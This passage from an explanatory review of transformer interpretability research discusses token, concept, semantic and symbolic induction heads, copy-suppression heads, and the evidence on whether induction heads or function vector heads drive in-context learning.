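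Few heads scored among the highest on both tests, and the two scores were uncorrelated. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads to "ane". This makes sense if a model can form a word's meaning only after it has processed the last token.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their averages over ordinary text. The prompts listed ten words and then began a parallel list of translations, synonyms or the same words. In Llama-2, the two groups mattered for different tasks.

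| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |

Either group can copy English words, so neither is essential for that. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with meaning too.

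When asked to repeat whole passages with 32 token heads disabled, models paraphrased them. Llama-2 turned "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" into "I have caught myself many times borrowing", and Llama-3 rewrote a short program loop as a one-line list expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, in which a person can grasp what a written word means but not how it is spelled; one patient read "canary" as "parrot". They chose 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it happens.

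The output of the concept heads seems not to be tied to any one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then gave the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. Doing the same with function vector heads, which carry the task, changed the output language but kept the word.

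### Relations and variables

Some heads reported as relatives of the induction head do not detect repeats. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and promote a related one. For example, a head might attend to "pen" and promote "writing" because a pen is used for writing. They took grammatical relations, such as verb and object, from a parser, and relations of meaning from a labelled collection of scientific abstracts.

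For each related pair of words, they selected the heads that attended mainly to the first word. They then measured what share of the total increase each head's output gave to tokens in the text went to the second word. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, this share came close to 0.3 in some heads for subjects and objects, but stayed below 0.1 when they replaced the second word with an arbitrary token. They found between 5 and 15 heads for each of seven relations of meaning, such as "part of" and "used for".

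Semantic induction heads may well be useful, but the test for them doesn't require the current token to have occurred before, so it has no equivalent of prefix matching. Their similarity to induction heads is that both raise the probability of something in the text.

Symbolic induction heads are closer to the original idea. A prompt might contain "dog cat dog" and "red blue red", then break off after "sun moon". "Moon" has not appeared earlier, so an ordinary induction head has no continuation to copy, but the pattern in the examples predicts "sun". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps by which Llama3-70B handles such rules. Heads in early layers replace each token with a variable, according to how it relates to the tokens around it, so both complete examples become X Y X. Symbolic induction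 heads in the middle layers continue the sequence of variables and predict X. Later heads look up the current value of X, which is "sun".

These heads apply the same rule, predicting what followed last time, to a different kind of content. Feucht and colleagues, however, regard Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads as function vector heads under another name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also classes "deduction heads" as a specialised variant of induction head. Deduction heads pass information one level up a tree in each of several layers, so a network can follow several branches in one pass.

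### Heads that lower what they find

Some heads attend to the token that induction would copy and then make the model less likely to predict it. These anti-induction heads score well on prefix matching and badly on copying when tested on repeated random text. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed one of them in detail, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7).

They describe the main job of L10H7 in three steps. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it is already in the text. L10H7 detects that prediction and attends back to "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

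The weights support this account. When L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 85 per cent of the vocabulary. When the model is predicting a given token, the head's strongest match is that same token for 96 per cent of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does apart from these two operations and measured how far the model's predictions on web text moved. Comparing that change with the change from removing the head's direct effect completely gives

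share explained = 1 − (change with only copy suppression kept) / (change with the head removed) = 76.9 per cent.

Copy suppression also seems to account for anti-induction. L10H7 ranked highest of all heads in GPT-2 Small both for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for copy suppression in a name-prediction task. Across several models, the two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive.

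If so, L10H7 has the same attention pattern as an induction head on the test text, but a different mechanism produces it. After A B … A, an induction head attends to B because A came before it, whereas L10H7 attends to B because earlier components have already predicted B, perhaps with the help of induction heads. L10H7 uses that prediction to find B, so it doesn't need information about which token preceded B.

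The bi-fan in yeast showed the opposite, with one wiring pattern producing several behaviours. This happens in transformers too. For example, D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit counts single tokens or matches long sequences depending on β, with no change to which head feeds which. The eight types of feed-forward loop would be a closer parallel to anti-induction. An induction circuit whose last head suppressed the token it found would be the same motif with one arrow switched from activation to repression. Some of the suppressing heads in the HAPAX models may work this way, but L10H7 does not.

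Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. When a copying head is removed, later heads have less to suppress, so the model's output changes less than it otherwise would. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the right name, and the two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the resulting compensation. This might partly explain the weak results when Saldaña Ulloa removed the top induction head from GPT-2 models, although nobody has tested this.

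Why L10H7 forms is unknown. It may limit overconfidence, since removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident. It may correct crude copying by earlier heads. Or it may cancel a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to write them out. Weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't fully explain it. McDougall and colleagues point out that a head's main use in the finished model may not be the reason it formed. L10H7 therefore has one of the best-documented functions of any head on the contribution reading, but its function on the selection reading is still open.

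### One kind or several

Almost any attention head can be described as finding a relevant place in the text and retrieving what is there, because attention consists of matching queries with keys and moving values. Grouping all these heads into one family is therefore informative only if they share something narrower. The obvious candidate is that the match depends on what came before the place where the head attends.

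| Head | What it looks for | What it does | Does the match depend on what came before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, statistical, n-gram | A place that follows the same token or tokens | Raises the token there | Yes, traced in small models |
| Translation, pattern matching | A place that follows something similar | Raises a translation or label | Apparently, from attention patterns |
| Concept | The end of the word due next | Raises the whole word | Probably, but the keys are untraced |
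| Symbolic | The next step in an abstract pattern | Passes on a variable | In the abstract pattern |
| Semantic | A word with a known partner | Raises the partner | Not required |
| Copy suppression | A token already predicted | Lowers that token | Only through the prediction |

The evidence for a single family is strongest in the first row, where one circuit covers all three kinds. Some heads also behave like more than one kind. On random text, Olsson and colleagues' translation head has the same attention pattern as a literal copying head. In Llama-2, the head with the third-highest token copying score also attends fairly strongly to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whether token or concept. In OLMo-2, some of the leading concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so one kind may have developed from the other.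 The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

The case for several kinds of head rests partly on the disabling experiments, which show that a model can lose literal copying and keep translation, or the reverse. This shows that different heads do the two jobs, but the heads may still work the same way, since disabling one of two heads with the same design and different inputs could also remove one ability and leave the other. Similarly, a cell can lose one feed-forward loop and keep another. Copy suppression is better evidence, because analysis of the weights shows a different kind of match. Semantic heads also fall outside the family by definition.

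Induction heads would therefore be better defined by what causes their attention than by its pattern. Suppose a head attends to B after A B … A. One could test it by changing the earlier A while holding fixed what the model has already predicted at the current position. If the head's attention leaves B, the match depends on what preceded B, and the head counts as an induction head as long as it also makes the model more likely to predict B or an equivalent. If the attention stays on B, as it should for L10H7, the head is doing something else. This test would include heads with GPT-2's position-shifting design, which also depend on the earlier A, and one could adapt it to concept heads by changing the word before the one they attend to.

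On this definition, "induction head" refers to a computation that can match or copy different things, and the two-head circuit is the best-understood way to do it. The usual surveys therefore find only some induction heads. In Llama-2, the leading concept heads' next-token attention on random text reached only about 0.20, so a survey that counted heads above 0.3 on repeated random tokens would probably miss most concept heads.

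## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in general

Induction heads almost certainly copy repeated text. Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads, including those that match and copy inexactly, might produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Their proposal concerns the fall in loss at later positions in a text, not success at tasks shown by examples, though they expected the two to go together on average. Much of the later disagreement is about whether the two do go together.

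### The best case for the larger claim

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 such tests on models at different stages of training. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads made the difference larger. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context, so a model that loses some of that knowledge benefits more from the context.

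Such tests are easy to interpret in a model without MLPs. Apart from some rescaling, the logits are then a sum of one term from each head and one term that depends only on the current token. All the in-context learning must therefore come from the heads, and removing a head measures its share. In a model with MLPs, the logits are no longer a simple sum of these terms. An MLP might work with input from either of two heads, so that removing just one has no effect, or removing a head might disrupt an MLP that never used the head's information.

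Olsson and colleagues did not run these tests on their largest models because of the compute required, and they rated their evidence for those models as weaker. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters N, and each test takes compute proportional to N, so a full set takes compute proportional to about N^1.33. Going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters therefore multiplies the compute by about 10,000.

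| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads supply some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads supply most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for large models therefore rests partly on extrapolation. They go through the same phase change as small models, and if they learned from context in some other way, we would expect these measurements to show some sign of it. Olsson and colleagues find a version of the common-cause objection the most compelling alternative. Larger models have room for more circuits that combine heads across layers, and above some size those circuits could account for more of the in-context learning.

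"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents as a puzzle that, after the phase change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Comparisons with the last of 8,192 tokens also vary little with model size, so the choice of positions isn't responsible. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that all the models improve by roughly the same amount. The same improvement is presumably harder for a model that already predicts well, but that doesn't explain why the amounts match.

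The constant score supports the extrapolation only if it measures the ability to learn a task from examples. Large models are far better at this than small ones, so a score that is the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model cannot be tracking that ability closely.

### Removing a few heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, directly tested learning from examples. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with their averages over ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

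In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit and an animal. In the two-label version of this task, examples with the same category pair as the question never shared a word with it, so literal copying was not enough. The table gives percentage accuracy with 10 examples for two-label tasks and 20 for four-label tasks.

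| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, words, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, words, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, words, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
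| InternLM2-20B, words, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing between two labels would give 50 per cent, so on the letter task Llama-3-8B lost nearly everything it had learned from the examples. Removing induction heads also hurt performance on ordinary language tasks. Llama-3-8B is better at judging whether a sentence is subjective with ten examples than with none. Removing the 1 per cent of its heads with the highest induction scores cut that improvement by 63.8 per cent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 per cent. Accuracy without examples generally fell less, so a general loss of ability does not fully explain the damage.

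Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar to the current token. This hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, and usually more in InternLM2-20B. They take this as evidence that the heads work by matching and copying. The evidence is weaker than it seems because every label in these prompts follows a colon, so at the final colon the intervention hides all the earlier labels from these heads, both right and wrong. The experiment shows that the heads are useful because they read labels, but it doesn't show how they favour the right one.

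Their tests on ordinary language were also all classification tasks, where the model chooses between labels already shown in the prompt. A head that finds a similar example and copies its label would do well at them. The results are good evidence for inexact copying in large models, but they don't show how a model produces an answer that no example contains. Crosbie and Shutova point out that removing one mechanism can't show whether others contribute.

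### Heads that carry the task

Other attention heads are a more likely source of answers that the prompt doesn't contain. In 2023, two groups found that some heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt. Adding this vector to a model's residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in twelve models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and Llama-2-7B.

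To find function vector heads, they gave a model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples were misleading. They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts where the answers were correct. The head's score is

function vector score = average of [P(correct, with the replacement) − P(correct, without it)].

Averaging a head's output over many prompts that pair countries with their capitals cancels out the particular countries and leaves what the prompts have in common. The average output doesn't contain the answer to the question at hand, so a head with a high score cannot be helping by copying that answer. This separates function vector heads from inexact induction heads, including the concept induction heads that carry a particular word.

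Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and shared 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function vector score.

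This relationship can mislead anyone who removes heads. Many function vector heads rank between the top 5 and the top 10 per cent by induction score, so a researcher who removes the top 10 per cent also removes them and may attribute their effect to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the tests a second time, sparing the top 2 per cent of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads and measured accuracy, with ten examples per task, on 19 tasks they had not used to find the function vector heads.

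Without this control, removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, which in turn did more than removing random heads. With the control, removing induction heads from models of more than 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest Pythia model they mattered about equally.

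The other measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function vector heads did. But the gap between the two effects narrowed as the models grew, which weakens the extrapolation on Olsson and colleagues' own measure. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results from small attention-only models, and Yin and Steinhardt do not resolve the discrepancy.

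The comparison somewhat favoured function vector heads. Their score measures how much they improve answers on tasks of this kind, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for the final test reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The advantage doesn't explain why removing induction heads was no worse than removing random ones. A more serious limit is that the random-token score mostly misses heads that match by meaning, so the experiment tests the literal form of the larger claim, not the inexact form that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

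Yin and Steinhardt suspect that earlier researchers mistook effects of function vector heads for effects of induction heads. This probably explains only part of Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they removed 1 or 3 per cent of heads, and at those percentages the two groups usually overlap little. The tasks also differ. In Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, as they describe them, the prompt does not contain the answer to the final question, so the model cannot copy it. Running the letter and word-pair tasks with induction heads removed but function vector heads kept would show how much each explanation contributes.

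### Adding copying to the training data

If induction heads drove learning from examples, extra training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short copying exercises, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural passages. This share fell steadily to zero, averaging a quarter. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions.

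The exercises did not reliably help. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On 19 tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, the models performed about equally at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly best.

Sabry and Belz also removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. The table shows how much this changed the score on the 19 tasks, as a percentage of the intact model's score.

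| Parameters | Natural text only, induction heads removed | Natural text only, random heads removed | Copying added, induction heads removed | Copying added, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

They conclude that the exercises produced more induction activity but that the models relied on it less, perhaps because the work was spread over several interchangeable heads. Both claims are doubtful. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had more heads with positive induction scores than the one trained with forward copying (12 against 6), and they appeared in earlier layers. After adjusting for the effect of removing random heads, the drop from removing induction heads is larger for the model with added copying at 0.5 billion parameters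 (14.1 points against 10.4) and smaller at 1 billion (11.9 against 15.5).

The removal test is also imprecise. Two per cent of a layer's 24 heads is less than one head, so the test presumably removed one head from each of the 30 layers, whether or not that layer contained a real induction head. It did not control for function vector heads either, which may be why these drops are larger than those Yin and Steinhardt found.

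The lack of improvement is better established than the reason for it. Natural text already gives a model plenty of reason to copy, so more copying practice may add little. The exercises also replaced some of the natural text that the other models trained on, and models trained with them predicted natural text worse at every size. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with the exercises and 14.1 without them.

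### A stage on the way to other heads

Induction heads might contribute to learning from examples indirectly, by turning into function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed the heads of the seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function vector scores rose, while no head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

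Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why the induction scores of some function vector heads fall during training. One is that induction is an early, simpler version of the function vector mechanism, and that some heads stop doing it once the better mechanism develops. The other is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first, since removing function vector heads with low induction scores also greatly harms in-context learning. But the first conjecture doesn't explain the function vector heads whose induction scores were never high.

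The HAPAX models formed function vector heads with hardly any strong induction heads, which suggests that induction is not a necessary stage. However, a weaker form of induction could still have helped them.

A small model makes it easier to see how one circuit might replace another. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with two attention layers on three tasks, each of which labelled the same 64 classes of item differently. The model was given four items with their labels, then had to label a fifth whose class was not among them. With no matching example to copy from, it had to infer which task the examples came from and recall that task's label for the fifth item.

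With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own circuit. At first the model did not use the examples and picked one of the item's possible labels, which was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Next it used the labels in the examples but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75 per cent. Finally the first layer joined each label to its item, the second layer gathered the results, and accuracy reached 100 per cent.

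Labels alone help by ruling out answers. Minegishi and colleagues worked this out for a simpler case with two tasks, K classes and K labels, where no class appears twice in a sequence. The item then has two possible labels, one per task. If one of them already belongs to an example, it must be wrong. The four examples use 4 of the K − 1 labels that are not the answer, so this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). Guessing in the remaining cases gives an accuracy of

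½ + 2/(K − 1),

which is 79 per cent for 8 classes and 56 per cent for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the prediction closely. The circuit may also explain why language models often do nearly as well when the answers in their examples are random, since it never uses the pairing.

The final circuit begins like the induction circuit, with a previous-token head that joins each label to the item before it. The second step differs because it combines information from several examples instead of retrieving one label. Minegishi and colleagues infer that learning to copy contributes to learning tasks, but they did not train a model on copying first to see whether it helped. They found a similar order of attention in GPT2-XL, where early layers link each label to its text and later ones attend to the labels, though this evidence comes from attention alone. In a model with two heads per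 layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though the circuits changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve in a large model doesn't rule out abrupt changes in its circuits.

### When copying from context fades

In-context learning can also disappear during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on artificial data where they could get the answer from either the context or their weights. The models first learned to use the context, then lost that ability and relied on their weights, while the training loss kept falling.

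In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to the heads. They used a two-layer attention-only model and handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each class with a permanent label. Every sequence showed two characters with their labels, then another character from one of the two classes. To test which strategy the model relied on, they swapped the two labels. The model then gives the swapped label if it relies on the context, and the permanent label if it relies on memory.

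Early in training, the model used an ordinary induction circuit to copy the label given in the context. By the end, it gave the character's permanent label from memory, but unexpectedly, it still copied that label from the context. The second-layer heads attended to the permanent label and copied it, regardless of which character it stood beside. Their function had hardly changed, but the first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

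Two experiments support this account. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, each version behaved as it had before, except those from the very start of training. When they instead froze the first layer partway through training, the model's behaviour stopped changing. The causal test for an induction head requires its attention to depend on what came before the attended token. By that test, a change in another layer stopped the second-layer heads from being induction heads.

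The two strategies also helped each other. On data that only the context could solve, a new model learned slowly, but one supplied with the final second layer learned fast. Even a second layer from a model that had never needed the context worked, provided it came from a middle stage of training. A simplified version of the researchers' toy model, with single numbers in place of vectors, shows how help and competition can coexist:

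L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] (1 − dbc)² + αa²d².

The variable a stands for the first layer's role in the context strategy, d for its role in the memory strategy, and b and c for the second-layer parts that both strategies share. The last term penalises having both a and d. The loss is μ when the model uses the context strategy (a = b = c = 1, d = 0) and zero when it uses the memory strategy (d = b = c = 1, a = 0). In the full version, d is a longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so the context strategy develops first and the memory strategy later replaces it.

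When μ is zero, the context strategy has no disadvantage and should last. Singh and colleagues reasoned that the disadvantage came from having to match two different drawings of the same character, so they trained a model in which the matching example was the identical image. The context strategy persisted, and in a 12-layer version it showed no sign of fading. Ordinary text is full of exact repeats, which may be one reason literal copying survives in language models. Looser forms of in-context learning might be more likely to fade.

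### Two questions under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" for two different measures. Copying can explain much of the fall in loss that Olsson and colleagues studied, but little of the accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt measured on tasks with nothing to copy. Crosbie and Shutova's tasks fall in between, because the model can copy the label from the examples but has to infer from them which label to choose.

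Researchers still disagree about whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models. If they do, exact and inexact induction heads together should still account for most of the fall in loss as models grow, but the narrowing gap in Yin and Steinhardt's tests suggests otherwise. A fair test would remove both exact and inexact induction heads from models well above 7 billion parameters and measure how much of the fall in loss remains.

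The narrower job is only a limited setback for a functional explanation. The evidence that training selects these heads comes from experiments that varied the benefit of copying, and it does not assume that copying explains learning from examples. A need to copy is also easier to test than a need to learn from context in general, because researchers can count how often a text repeats itself. On the contribution reading, however, researchers have to specify which capacity the heads contribute to and in what size of model, because a claim about their part in learning tasks may be true of a model with 70 million parameters but false of one with 7 billion.

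Gradient descent responds only to the loss at the network's current weights, so a head cannot form *because* it will later become a function vector head. If induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads, that describes how the network develops and does not give induction heads a second function. By contrast, the shared second layer in Singh and colleagues' experiment may have had two functions at once on the selection reading, because both strategies were already lowering the loss while it formed.

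Heads that change function during training also make it harder to judge how much copying explains. If a head forms because it copies and later becomes a function vector head, copying explains why a specialised head arose there, but not what the head does in the finished model. A survey of induction heads in finished models would omit that head, even though the need to copy helped produce it.
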